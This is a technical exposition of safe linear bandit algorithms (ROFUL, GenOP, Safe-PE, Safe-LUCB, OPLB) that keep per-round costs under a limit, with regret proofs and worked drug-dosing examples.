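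The algorithm begins by playing random actions at distance ε from x0, which are safe because ε is small compared with the limit. To see why two local pieces can be enough, suppose that the safe action has zero cost and that every action's pessimistic cost exceeds its true cost by less than ι. Any action whose cost is below b − ι then passes the test unchanged. An action with a cost between b − ι and b may fail, but it passes after being moved a short distance toward x0, and it stays within the part of the segment that the assumption makes available. The regret bound gains an additional term of order 1/(ε²ι²). The assumption isn't strictly weaker than star-convexity, since the action set in the trial with single drugs is star-convex but doesn't contain a full neighbourhood around no treatment.

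### Shrinking can make a safe action unsafe

The argument for interpolation used a linear cost, but it also works for a convex one, because the cost of a mixture is then at most the weighted average of the costs of the two actions. Without convexity, the argument can fail. Suppose a single drug with a dose x between 0 and 1 has the cost 4x(1−x), and the limit is 0.5. Doses of 0 and 1 both have cost 0, but a dose of 0.5 has cost 1, twice the limit. Only doses up to 0.146 or from 0.854 are safe.

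Now let x0 = 0 and let the candidate be the full dose, which is safe, though the learner doesn't know this. If the candidate's pessimistic cost is 0.6, the weight formula gives γ = 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The learner therefore reduces a safe dose to an unsafe one, because a dose of 0.83 has a cost of 0.56, above the limit of 0.5.

A lottery between the two doses avoids the problem because no patient receives a dose in the middle. The lottery's average cost is linear in its probabilities, whatever the shape of the cost function, so Pacchiano and colleagues can extend their method for expected-cost limits to general non-linear rewards and costs. The regret then depends on the eluder dimension of the possible functions, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which a function's values at the earlier inputs do not determine its value at the next one. For linear functions,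 this dimension is about d.

### Several linear measurements and a convex set

The learner can handle some known non-linear constraints without randomizing between actions. Hutchinson and colleagues consider a learner that observes n noisy measurements of Ax, where A is an unknown n × d matrix, and must keep Ax inside a known convex set G. They call this a linked convex constraint. For example, a doctor might accept a moderate drop in liver function or a moderate rise in blood pressure, but not both. The pair of side effects then has to stay inside a disc, which separate limits on each can't describe.

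The safe action is x0 = 0, and G must contain a ball of radius r around the origin. This radius replaces the safety margin and is how far the side effects can move in any direction before they might leave G.

For each action, the confidence bounds give a box of possible values of Ax. It is centred on the estimate, and it extends by the confidence width, β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, on either side of each coordinate. An action belongs to the pessimistic set if its whole box lies in G, and to the optimistic set if any part of its box does. (At this point the text of the 2023 paper has the two descriptions the wrong way round, but the argument that follows uses the sets correctly.)

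Moving a point of G toward the origin creates a known amount of room on all sides, which the learner can use to work out how far to shrink an optimistic candidate x̃ so that its whole box fits into G. If u is in G and α is between 0 and 1, then G contains the ball of radius (1−α)r around αu. Every point of that ball is a mixture of u, with weight α, and a point in the ball of radius r around the origin. Both are in G, so their mixture is too, because G is convex.

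Let w be the width of x̃. Since x̃ is in the optimistic set, its box contains some point u of G. Shrinking x̃ by the factor α shrinks its box too, and the smaller box contains αu. Any other point of the smaller box differs from αu by at most 2αw in each coordinate, so its distance from αu is at most 2√n·αw. The box fits into G if

2√n·αw ≤ (1−α)r.

The largest weight γ that passes the safety test is at least as large as the α that makes the two sides equal. The width of the played action γx̃ is γw, which is at least αw. It follows that

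1 − γ ≤ (2√n/r) × (the width of the played action).

For n = 4, r = 0.4 and a played action with width 0.02, the learner shrinks its candidate by at most a fifth. The bound is useful because it depends on the width of the played action, and the elliptical potential lemma limits the sum of these widths. The learner therefore has to shrink its candidates less and less on average. With a single cost limit, n is 1 and r is b, so the bound becomes 2/b times the width.

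*Optimistic Algorithms for Safe Linear Bandits Under General Constraints* (Hutchinson, Zibaie and colleagues, 2025) removes the factor √n by requiring G to contain a box instead of a ball. The uncertainty is also a box, so the proof no longer converts between the two shapes. If the box extends by r̄ in each coordinate, the bound is 2/r̄ times the width. This improves the bound when many side effects have separate limits, because the largest box is then as wide as the largest ball. When G is a ball, the largest box inside it is smaller by a factor of √n, and the two bounds agree.

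### Which non-convex limits still allow interpolation

The same 2025 paper allows G to be non-convex, as long as it is a union of convex pieces that all contain a common box around the origin. The previous proof needs only one change, which is to use the room that shrinking u toward the origin creates inside the piece containing u. In one experiment, G is the union of a square and a diamond, which form an eight-pointed star. This G contains the segment from its centre to any of its points, although a segment between two tips can leave it.

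The example with the cost 4x(1−x) doesn't meet this condition, because the upper interval of safe doses doesn't contain 0. No amount of data would make interpolation from 0 work there, since the middle of the segment is unsafe.

A non-convex G makes the candidate harder to compute. For a union of N cones or norm balls, Hutchinson and colleagues replace the exact search for the candidate with 4Nd² convex problems per round, or 800 for two pieces and ten drugs (N = 2, d = 10). This raises the regret from order d√T to order d^1.5·√T.

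They also apply the method to electricity pricing. A supplier sets the next day's prices without knowing how customers will respond, and the resulting demand must respect the voltage and line limits of a 22-node grid. The simulation replaces these non-convex, highly irregular limits with a known convex region inside the true safe region. This preserves the guarantee but rules out some demands the grid could have handled, and the regret doesn't count the reward lost as a result.

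All of this assumes that the response Ax is linear and that the learner knows G. If the cost is an unknown non-linear function of the action, the learner can model it as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby points are correlated. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that, for many common choices of correlation, the data and computation that existing methods need grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The existing regret guarantees also assume that the best action lies strictly inside the limit, which is seldom true with a linear reward.

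### Limits on the cost that actually occurs

If the learner plays an action whose expected cost is exactly b and the noise is symmetric, the patient's realised cost exceeds b about half the time. Dragazis and Pacchiano's August 2026 method limits the realised cost instead of the expected cost.

In their model, patient t has a vector of features φ_t, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and the learner chooses a single dose s between 0 and 1. The benefit and the harm are

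g(s)(θ·φ_t + noise) and g(s)(a·φ_t + noise),

where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. If κ describes the size of the cost noise, the realised cost stays within b with probability at least 1−δ whenever

g(s)(a·φ_t + κ√(2 log(1/δ))) ≤ b.

If g(s) = s, b = 0.4, κ = 0.2, δ = 0.01 and a patient has a·φ_t = 0.5, a limit on the expected cost would allow a dose of 0.8. The noise allowance is 0.61, so the limit on the realised cost allows a dose of only 0.36. The probability δ applies to each patient separately, so a trial with 1,000 patients could still have about ten violations. To cover all of them at once, the learner would have to replace δ with δ/1,000, which raises the allowance to 0.96 and lowers the dose to 0.27.

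The rule interpolates between no treatment and the full dose. Because the safe action has zero cost, the weight g(s) reduces to b divided by an upper bound on the cost of the full dose, where the bound includes the noise allowance. Reducing the dose also reduces this allowance, so some positive dose is always safe.

That depends on the noise shrinking to zero as the dose does. In an appendix, Hutchinson and colleagues consider realised costs whose noise is the same size for every action. The learner then has to shrink G by a fixed allowance on all sides, and the safe action needs more slack than that allowance. With an allowance of 0.61 and a limit of 0.4, the learner could not certify any action as safe, including giving no treatment.

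The algorithm of Dragazis and Pacchiano divides each measurement by g(s), which turns the problem into ordinary linear regression on the patients' features. It skips patients who received no dose, since they provide no information. For each new patient it computes an optimistic benefit and a pessimistic harm. If the optimistic benefit is positive, it gives the largest dose that satisfies the rule under the pessimistic harm, and otherwise it gives nothing. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, with a leading factor that grows like 1/b. This regret is measured against the best dose that obeys the same rule, so the bound excludes the reward lost by using the stricter rule. A second version handles general non-linear functions of the patient's features, and its regret bound involves the eluder dimension. The effect of the dose must still enter through the known function g.

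Dividing by g(s) also makes a very small dose as informative as a full one, because signal and noise shrink together. Real measurements usually contain some instrument error that doesn't depend on the dose. At low doses this error would be much larger than the signal, and the learner would learn less from cautious rounds than the theory assumes.

In simulations with limits from 0.1 to 1, the realised cost exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a baseline that limits only the expected cost. The two rules behave very differently, but the baseline was designed for a different goal, as Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge. They also ran an experiment with data on ageing batteries, using the charging current as the dose, the change in voltage as the reward and the temperature as the cost. They first fitted a linear model to about half of the data, then treated the fitted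 parameters as the truth when testing the algorithm on the rest. The experiment therefore shows how the algorithm performs with realistic features, but not how it performs when the linear model is wrong.

### When the linear model is wrong

The confidence bounds account for noise but are valid only if the cost is linear. If it isn't, the probability δ no longer describes the risk, and more data can increase that risk.

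Suppose a drug has a true toxicity of 0.8x² at dose x, with a limit of 0.4, so that doses up to about 0.71 are safe. The safe action x0 is a dose of 0.3, which has a toxicity of 0.072, and the learner has given it to 15,000 patients. A linear model fitted to these data estimates the toxicity at 0.24 per unit of dose. With ρ = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the confidence width at the full dose, x = 1, is 0.13. The pessimistic estimate of the full dose's toxicity is therefore 0.37, which passes the safety test, but the true toxicity is 0.8, twice the limit. Early in the trial, the confidence width would have been too large for the full dose to pass. Repeating x0 reduced the uncertainty due to noise but not the error from assuming a linear model. If toxicity levelled off at higher doses instead of accelerating, the same extrapolation would overestimate it, which is the safer error.

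A learner can protect itself if it knows how wrong the model might be. Say the true cost of every action differs from a·x by at most η. The past errors then distort the estimate of a, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality they shift the estimated cost of x by at most η√t·‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}. Adding the model error at x itself gives a total allowance of

η(1 + √t·‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹})

on top of the usual width. For an action that the learner has played in a quarter of all rounds, this is at most 3η.

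Unlike the usual width, this allowance never falls below η. A safe action with a margin smaller than η can't pass the enlarged test, however often the learner plays it. The best action tends to lie at the limit, so the learner may have to stay a fixed distance away from it forever, and the regret would then grow in proportion to T.

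## Picking an optimistic direction and shrinking it: the ROFUL algorithm

The safety test keeps a bad candidate from doing harm, but the candidate can still waste rounds. ROFUL (Restrained Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty for Linear bandits), which Hutchinson and colleagues introduced in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, picks the candidate that looks best under optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. Its safe action is the origin, so the safety margin is b, and interpolating means scaling the candidate down.

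Let S_a be a known upper bound on the length of the cost vector a. In round t, the learner does the following:

1. It computes the estimates θ̂_t and â_t from the past rounds.
2. It forms the pessimistic set P_t and the optimistic set O_t.
3. It finds the candidate x̃_t, the action in O_t with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, θ̂_t·x + β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}.
4. It computes a fallback weight, which is the smaller of 1 and b/(S_a‖x̃_t‖). If the candidate is the zero action, this weight is 1.
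5. It finds the largest weight between 0 and 1 that brings the candidate into P_t, and takes γ_t to be the larger of this weight and the fallback weight.
6. It plays x_t = γ_t x̃_t and records the reward and the cost.

The fallback covers actions of length at most b/S_a, which are safe whatever a is. The fallback matters mostly at the start. In the first round every estimated cost is zero, so the pessimistic cost of x is β_1‖x‖/√λ, which is at least S_a‖x‖ because β_1 includes the term √λ·S. The test therefore certifies a weight of at most b/(S_a‖x̃_1‖), and the fallback allows at least as much. In every round the played action is either in P_t or no longer than b/S_a, so it is safe whenever the confidence bounds hold.

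The regret proof assumes that the action set is star-shaped around the origin, that actions have length at most 1, and that the best safe action has a positive reward. It also assumes b ≤ S_a, since otherwise the learner would know from the start that every action is safe. The action set and the limit can change between rounds, because the proof treats each round separately.

### One round in numbers

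Suppose the estimated cost vector is (0.5, 0.5), the limit is 0.65, S_a is 2, and V_t is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so the learner knows much more about the first drug than the second. We use β_t = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, although its formula would give at least 2 with this norm bound.

Let the candidate be (0.6, 0.8). Its estimated cost is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70, and its confidence width is

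√(0.6²/100 + 0.8²/4) = 0.404.

Its optimistic cost is 0.296, so it belongs to O_t even though its estimated cost is over the limit. Its pessimistic cost is 1.104. Because the safe action is the origin, the pessimistic cost is proportional to the weight γ, and the largest weight that passes the test is γ = 0.65/1.104 = 0.589. The fallback weight is only 0.65/2 = 0.325, so the learner uses 0.589 and plays (0.353, 0.471).

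That play adds a little information in the candidate's direction and reduces its width from 0.404 to 0.393. With much more data on the second drug, so that V_t has entries 100 and 100, the width would be 0.1, the pessimistic cost 0.8, and the weight 0.65/0.8 = 0.813. If the estimated cost stayed at 0.70, the candidate would leave O_t once its width fell below 0.05, and the learner would have to propose a different action.

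### How much the learner has to shrink

Write W̃_t for the confidence width of the candidate and W_t for that of the played action. Since the candidate is in O_t, its estimated cost is at most b + W̃_t. Its pessimistic cost is one width higher, so it is at most b + 2W̃_t. Scaling the candidate by b/(b + 2W̃_t) brings this cost down to b or less, and the scaled action is available because the action set is star-shaped. The largest certified weight is at least as large, so

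γ_t ≥ b/(b + 2W̃_t).

In the worked round this guarantees a weight of at least 0.446, and the actual weight was 0.589.

The elliptical potential lemma needs the width of the played action, which is W_t = γ_t W̃_t. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by b + 2W̃_t gives γ_t b + 2W_t ≥ b, and therefore

1 − γ_t ≤ (2/b)W_t.

This is the bound given above for convex constraint sets, which needed a geometric argument. With a single limit, algebra is enough.

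### The regret bound

The regret of a round splits into two parts:

θ·(x\* − x_t) = θ·(x\* − x̃_t) + θ·(x̃_t − x_t).

The first part is the error in choosing the candidate. When the confidence bounds hold, x\* is in O_t, so the candidate's upper confidence bound is at least θ·x\*. The first part is therefore at most 2W̃_t, as in the proof for ordinary optimism.

In the paper's appendix, equations 12 and 16 use the pessimistic set P_t where this step needs the optimistic set O_t. As printed, the inequality could fail because x\* may lie outside P_t. The algorithm maximises over O_t, so correcting the symbol makes the proof sound.

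The fallback lets us bound W̃_t in terms of W_t, the width of the played action. Candidates have length at most 1, so γ_t is at least b/S_a, and W̃_t is at most (S_a/b)W_t. The first part is then at most (2S_a/b)W_t.

The second part is the reward lost by shrinking. It equals (1 − γ_t)θ·x̃_t, which is at most (1 − γ_t)‖θ‖, and by the previous bound at most (2‖θ‖/b)W_t. Adding the two parts and applying the elliptical potential lemma gives

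R_T ≤ 2((‖θ‖ + S_a)/b)·β_T·√(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))),

with probability at least 1−δ. Since β_T is of order √d, the regret is of order d√T/b, up to logarithmic factors.

The first part can be negative. In the two-drug trial, if the learner proposes the unsafe mix (0.8, 0.6) and shrinks it to the true limit, the first part is −0.21 and the second is 0.47, so the learner still loses 0.26 in that round.

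The fallback shortens the proof, but the rate doesn't depend on it. If W̃_t is at most b/2, the test alone gives a weight of at least 1/2, so W̃_t is at most 2W_t. If W̃_t is larger, W_t is at least b/4. The regret in one round is at most 2‖θ‖, so it is then at most (8‖θ‖/b)W_t. In both cases, the regret of the round is at most a constant times W_t/b.

The bound describes how the regret grows but is a poor estimate of its size. For example, the bound is about 27,000 with two drugs, 50,000 rounds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, norm bounds of √2, ‖θ‖ = 1, b = 0.5, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01. A learner that never treated anyone would have a regret of at most 50,000.

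### Choosing directions instead of actions

If the best action x\* could be lengthened without breaking the limit or leaving the action set, the longer action would have a higher reward, so x\* would not be the best. The best action is therefore the longest safe action in its direction, and each direction contains only one action worth considering. For this reason, Hutchinson and colleagues describe the safe linear bandit as a problem of choosing directions. The learner is uncertain about both the reward in each direction and how far it can safely go.

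In the two-drug trial, the directions compare as follows:

| Direction | Reward per unit length | Longest safe length | Reward at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug alone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| (0.26, 0.97), the direction of x\* | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Second drug alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Ranking directions by reward alone would favour (0.8, 0.6), and ranking them by reward per unit of harm would favour the second drug alone, but neither direction is best. ROFUL uses the optimistic set to compare directions, because that set reflects how far each one might extend. It uses the pessimistic set only to decide how far to go in the chosen direction.

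An unsafe candidate can't stay in the optimistic set O_t indefinitely if its width W̃_t keeps falling. If its true cost is c, its estimated cost is at least c − W̃_t, so it can be in O_t only while W̃_t is at least (c − b)/2. For the mix (0.8, 0.6), which has a cost of 0.76, this threshold is 0.18. Once the width falls below that, only shorter mixes in the same direction can be candidates, and their lower rewards make the algorithm more likely to choose the direction of x\*.

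### How often the direction is wrong

Let Δ_min be the smallest reward gap among the feasible actions that do not point in the direction of x\*. If it is positive, the number of rounds in which ROFUL plays a wrong direction is at most

32S²β_T²d log(1 + T/(λd))/(b²Δ_min²),

where S bounds the lengths of both θ and a. This grows only like the square of log T.

To prove this, let v_t be the longest feasible action in the candidate's direction. It can't be longer than the candidate, because a longer feasible action would also be in O_t and would have a higher upper confidence bound. The loss due to direction alone, θ·(x\* − v_t), is zero when the direction is right and at least Δ_min when it is wrong. By the same two steps as in the regret proof, this loss is at most (4S/b)W_t.

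A number that is either zero or at least Δ_min is at most its square divided by Δ_min. The total loss due to direction is therefore at most a constant times the sum of the squared widths. As in the proof of the potential lemma, the squared lengths that determine these widths sum to order d log T. Dividing the bound on the total loss by Δ_min bounds the number of wrong directions.

The gap Δ_min is positive only if the best safe reward in every other direction is lower than that in the best direction by at least some fixed amount. In the two-drug trial with all mixes allowed, Δ_min is zero, because directions very close to that of x\* have almost the same reward. If each patient can receive only one of the two drugs, the best safe rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. With S = λ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bound on the number of wrong directions is then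 about 340,000 for a million rounds. For 10,000 rounds it is about 200,000, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds.

A learner that knows Δ_min can use the bound to decide when to stop exploring directions. PD-ROFUL, a problem-dependent variant, runs ROFUL until it has played one direction more times than the bound for all wrong directions combined. That direction must be the right one, and finding it takes at most about twice as many rounds as the bound. PD-ROFUL then restarts in one dimension and chooses only the length. Its regret is of order d²/(b²Δ_min) + √T/b, so the dimension d no longer multiplies √T.

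The search phase can be too long to be useful. In the test with ten separate drugs, Hutchinson and colleagues raised the limit from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowered S from 2 to 1.5 so that this phase would end before the simulation did.

### Eliminating directions in phases

Safe Phased Elimination (Safe-PE), the algorithm described above for action sets made of k rays, achieves its √(dT) rate because its confidence bounds are narrower than ROFUL's. ROFUL's bounds must hold for every direction at once, and its choice of action depends on all the noise so far, so β_t includes a factor of √d. Safe-PE needs bounds for only k directions. Within a phase, it picks each action by its confidence width, which depends on the earlier actions in the phase but not on their measured rewards or costs. The noise in the phase is therefore independent of the choice of actions, and a standard bound for independent noise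 applies.

The resulting factor is

β = ρ√(2 log(4kJ/δ)) + √λ·S,

where J is the number of phases. For ten drugs, ten directions, 50,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the multiplier of ρ is 4.7, compared with 12.7 for ROFUL. If k were 2^d, the logarithm would grow like d and the advantage would disappear.

Safe-PE starts every direction at length b/S, or at the full length of its ray if that is shorter, and never shortens a direction that survives. After each phase, it computes its estimates from that phase's data alone. It discards a direction only if an optimistic estimate of its reward, plus an allowance of 2S/b times the width, falls below a pessimistic estimate for the best direction. The allowance accounts for the part of the direction not yet certified. An ordinary elimination rule has no such allowance, so it could discard a good direction that looks poor because the learner has certified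 only a short piece of it.

The second factor of 1/b in its regret bound comes from lengthening the surviving directions. A direction's length can grow by a factor of up to S/b from one phase to the next, so the proof multiplies the old width by this factor to bound the uncertainty at the new length.

Safe-PE's constants are also much larger than ROFUL's. With S = ‖θ‖ = 1 and b = 0.4, the number that multiplies β and the square root is 10 for ROFUL and 800 for Safe-PE. At the same horizon and δ, Safe-PE's bound would become smaller than ROFUL's only at roughly 10,000 dimensions. ROFUL's lower regret in the ten-direction simulation is therefore unsurprising, though the simulation had only three trials. In that simulation, θ and a both equaled the first coordinate vector and b was 0.5, so the best action was half a dose of the first drug. Hutchinson and colleagues gave the learner a norm bound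 of 2 because a bound of 1 would have revealed from the start that half a dose was safe. They add that elimination algorithms often do worse in practice than algorithms based on upper confidence bounds, even when the elimination algorithms have better guarantees.

### ROFUL and fixed inflation

Earlier algorithms, such as that of Pacchiano and colleagues, choose their action directly from the pessimistic set. Since x\* may not be in that set, they inflate the optimism about reward to compensate. Hutchinson and colleagues adapt this approach to round-wise limits under the name GenOP (Generic Optimism-Pessimism). In each round it plays the action in P_t that maximises

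θ̂_t·x + κβ_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, with κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b,

where S_θ is the known bound on the length of θ. Its regret bound has the same form as ROFUL's, but with 2(1 + S_θ/b) in place of 2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b. ROFUL has the smaller bound when

S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b.

This favours ROFUL when the learner has greatly overestimated the possible rewards and when the limit is nearly as large as the highest cost the learner considers possible. The two methods have similar bounds on wrong directions. GenOP's is larger by a factor of (1 + b/(2S))², which is at most 2.25.

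The practical difference is that GenOP fixes κ in advance from worst-case values. Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Exploiting Problem Geometry in Safe Linear Bandits*, an earlier version of the paper, show that ROFUL can also be written as an inflation method, with a factor that depends on the action and on the data. Let α be the largest factor by which x can be lengthened while staying in O_t. The inflation is then

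κ_t(x) = α + (α − 1)·θ̂_t·x/(β_t‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}).

With this factor, the inflated value of x equals the ordinary upper confidence bound of αx, its optimistic extension.

As the uncertainty about costs disappears, κ_t falls to 1 in directions where the action set ends before the cost limit is reached, because α then becomes exactly 1. Where the cost limit comes first, α − 1 is close to 2/b times the confidence width. Dividing by that width leaves a constant, so κ_t tends to 1 + 2θ·x/b, not to 1 as the earlier version concludes. In the two-drug trial, the longest safe action for the first drug alone has a reward of 0.4, so κ_t tends to 3. For the second drug alone, the full dose is safe with room to spare, so κ_t falls to 1. ROFUL's factor therefore depends on the actual reward and on whether the cost limit binds, while GenOP's is 6 in every direction when S_θ = 1.

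Hutchinson and colleagues compared ROFUL and GenOP in two sets of 30 simulated trials. Each trial had two dimensions and ten randomly drawn directions. They drew θ and a uniformly from [−1, 1]², gave the learner norm bounds of √2 and used noise with standard deviation 0.1. In the first set, they drew b between 0.25 and 1 and ran 50,000 rounds. ROFUL had lower average regret. In the second, they drew b between 0.05 and 0.25 and ran 100,000 rounds. Average regret was similar, but GenOP's results varied less from trial to trial.

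Hutchinson and colleagues consider these results consistent with the comparison of the bounds. The direction is right, but the bounds favour GenOP more than the simulations do. Since both norm bounds were √2, ROFUL's regret bound was smaller only in trials where b exceeded ‖θ‖. With these distributions, that happens in about a third of trials in the first set and about one in fifty in the second. ROFUL nevertheless did better on average in the first set and about equally well in the second. One possible explanation is that GenOP's κ, which ranges from 3.8 to 12.3 in the first set and from 12.3 to 58 in the second, makes the learner explore heavily.

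The earlier version of the paper reported that ROFUL outperformed the fixed-inflation method in every setting tested. It also proposed C-ROFUL, which uses the smaller of the two inflation factors for each action. C-ROFUL has the same regret bound as GenOP and still adapts to the data. In 30 trials with a box-shaped action set, ROFUL and C-ROFUL had lower average regret than fixed inflation for nearly the whole run.

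### Finding the candidate

With ten rays, finding the candidate takes little computation. The upper confidence bound is convex, so along a ray it is highest at one of the two ends. The learner computes how far each ray extends in the optimistic set, then picks whichever of the ten end points and the origin has the highest bound.

Most action sets offer no such shortcut. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026) explains that, even without a safety limit, optimistic selection over a convex set is generally not a convex problem, because it maximises a convex function. Such a function can have many separate peaks on the boundary of the set. *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization* (2025) proves that no efficient method exists for some action sets, and gives efficient algorithms for ellipsoids centred on the origin. ROFUL has the further difficulty that its optimistic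 set is usually not convex, even when the action set is.

For this reason, Gangrade and Saligrama call a method that shrinks doubly optimistic candidates computationally infeasible. The learner can replace the confidence ellipsoids with larger polytopes that each have 2d corners, then solve a simpler problem for each combination of corners. With m constraints, it must solve (2d)^(m+1) problems per round. For ten drugs, that is 400 problems with one constraint and 160,000 with three. A method that stays in the pessimistic set can use the same relaxation and solve only 20 problems, because it has to be optimistic only about the reward. Drawing the candidate at random avoids the optimistic search.

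The search is also easy in the dosing model of Dragazis and Pacchiano, where the learner picks only the dose and the optimistic reward has a closed form.

The harder search can give a lower regret bound. Zhang and colleagues study a learner that can query an action's feedback in quantum superposition, and their tractable algorithm has a regret bound that grows like d². Maximising an optimistic reward under optimistic constraints lowers the bound to d^1.5, but that problem is again generally non-convex.

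## Staying inside the safe set and using the mixture only in the proof

ROFUL looks for a candidate outside the certified region and then shrinks it toward the safe action. Two earlier algorithms, Safe-LUCB and OPLB, choose only from the pessimistic set P_t, so they don't need this step. Their regret proofs still use a mixture of the safe action and the best action x\*. The learner never has to compute this mixture, and couldn't, because x\* is unknown.

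### Safe-LUCB explores at random first

Amani and colleagues designed Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound) for the earlier version of the model, in which reward and cost depend on the same unknown vector θ and the learner measures only the reward. The expected cost of an action is θ·(Bx), where the learner knows the matrix B. (The paper minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, which only changes signs.)

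Suppose B swaps the two coordinates, so that the toxicity of each drug equals the effectiveness of the other. Giving only the first drug then measures how toxic the second drug is. However often the learner repeats this, it finds out nothing about the toxicity of the first drug.

Safe-LUCB therefore plays random actions for its first T′ rounds. It draws them uniformly from the actions with ‖Bx‖ ≤ b/S, which are safe for every θ of length at most S. The action set must be convex and contain a small ball around the origin so that the draws cover every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of V_t then grows in proportion to T′, and the length ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹} of every action falls at least as fast as 1/√T′. After this phase, the learner plays the action in P_t with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.

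The usual regret proof fails in the second phase because x\* may lie outside P_t, and every action in P_t may then have an optimistic reward below θ·x\*. Amani and colleagues call this shortfall the "regret of safety".

The regret of safety depends on the slack of the best action, b − a·x\*. This differs from the safety margin Γ, which is the slack of the safe action. If the learner knows a positive lower bound on the best action's slack, it can explore until the widths are small enough that x\* is in P_t in every later round. The regret of safety is then zero, and the total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

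The required number of exploratory rounds is proportional to log T divided by the square of the slack. For example, suppose the actions are all vectors of length at most 1 in two dimensions, with B swapping the coordinates, b = 0.4, S = λ = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, δ = 0.01 and exploratory actions of length 0.4. If T is one million, a slack of 0.1 requires about 25,800 exploratory rounds, and a slack of 0.05 requires four times as many. Amani and colleagues note that the learner can remove the dependence on T by intersecting all its confidence sets so far. P_t then never shrinks, so x\* stays in it once it has entered.

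When the limit binds, as in the two-drug trial, the best action has no slack. The regret bound is then of order T^(2/3), as it is when the slack is unknown. The proof shrinks x\* toward the origin until it lies in P_t. If w is the confidence width of the cost of x\*, the weight left on x\* is at least b/(b + 2w), so the shrunken action loses at most a fraction 2w/b of the reward. After T′ exploratory rounds, w is of order 1/√T′. The total loss is then of order T′ for exploring plus T/√T′ for playing safe, and the two terms balance when T′ is of order T^(2/3).

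A variant called GSLUCB computes a lower bound on the slack while it explores and stops exploring once it has explored long enough for that bound. It has no regret analysis of its own, but in a simulation with finitely many arms and positive slack, it did better than assuming zero slack.

### OPLB widens the reward bonus

The loss in this proof depends on the width at x\*, an action the learner may never play. Safe-LUCB keeps this width small by exploring in every direction. Pacchiano and colleagues found in 2020 that a larger bonus for uncertain rewards can replace the exploration phase if the learner measures costs as well as rewards.

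Their algorithm is OPLB (optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit). In each round it draws its action from a probability distribution, called a policy, and the limit applies only to the policy's average cost. Because rewards and costs are linear, the expected reward and cost of a policy depend only on its average action, written x_π. OPLB considers only policies whose pessimistic average cost is at most b, and among these it picks the one with the highest value of

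θ̂_t·x_π + κβ_t‖x_π‖_{V_t⁻¹}, with κ = 1 + 2/Γ.

Ordinary optimism has κ = 1. With a margin of 0.4, κ is 6.

The larger bonus works because each round gives feedback on both reward and cost. If x\* is not yet certified, its cost must still be uncertain, and so must its reward, since both widths come from the same matrix V_t. A large enough bonus leads the learner to play certified policies that lean toward x\*, which reduces both uncertainties.

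This link is missing in the example where B swaps the coordinates, because the learner can know an action's reward well and know almost nothing about its cost. So Pacchiano and colleagues say that their method gives a √T rate in the Safe-LUCB setting only in special cases.

### Where the factor comes from

Let x\* be the average action of the best policy, with expected reward r\*, and let r0 be the expected reward of the safe action x0. If x\* passes the safety test, the learner could have chosen it, and the usual argument applies. Otherwise, the proof takes the mixture γx\* + (1−γ)x0 with the largest γ that passes the test, and compares its loss in reward relative to x\* with its bonus.

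**The weight.** The true cost of x\* is at most b, so its pessimistic cost is at most two widths higher, b + 2w. The safe action has a known cost, so the weight formula is exact, and it gives

γ ≥ Γ/(Γ + 2w).

Rearranging this yields 1 − γ ≤ 2γw/Γ.

The expected reward of the mixture is γr\* + (1−γ)r0. If r0 is not negative, the mixture loses at most (1−γ)r\* compared with x\*. If r\* is also at most 1, this loss is at most 2γw/Γ.

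The mixture's estimated reward is at most one width below its true reward, and the bonus adds κ widths. Its optimistic value therefore exceeds its true reward by at least κ − 1 widths. The mixture's width is at least γw, so the excess is at least (κ−1)γw.

With κ = 1 + 2/Γ, the excess is at least 2γw/Γ, which is enough to offset the loss. γ and w cancel, so the same κ works in every round, however uncertain x\* is.

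In the two-drug trial, Γ is 0.4 and r\* is 0.79. If w is 0.1, the weight is at least 2/3. At that weight, the mixture loses 0.26 in reward and has an excess of at least 0.33. If w falls to 0.01, the weight rises to 0.95, the loss falls to 0.04 and the excess to 0.05.

OPLB compares the mixture with other policies, so the policy it picks has an optimistic value at least as high as the mixture's, and hence at least r\*. The step that failed for Safe-LUCB therefore holds for OPLB.

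The proof uses both ends of the assumed reward range, r0 ≥ 0 to drop the safe action's share of the reward and r\* ≤ 1 to replace r\* with a number the learner knows. If rewards could reach 10, the same argument would require κ = 1 + 20/Γ.

The regret bound now follows much as it does without a limit. The regret in one round is at most κ + 1 times the width of the chosen policy's average action, but the potential lemma applies to the actions the learner draws, not to their averages. Each draw equals the average in expectation, so the differences largely cancel, and a concentration inequality bounds what remains by a term of order √T. The total regret is of order d√T/Γ, up to logarithmic factors, with probability at least 1−2δ.

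### Leaving out the safe direction

The weight formula is exact here because the learner estimates only the cost of the part of each action perpendicular to x0. To isolate that part, Pacchiano and colleagues replace each measured cost z_t with

z_t − (x_t·x0/‖x0‖²)c0.

Suppose the safe action is half a dose of the first drug, with a cost of 0.1. A full dose then costs 0.2. If a patient receives the mix (0.6, 0.3) and the measured cost is 0.27, the first drug accounts for 0.12 of it. The remaining 0.15 is a noisy measurement of the cost of 0.3 of a dose of the second drug.

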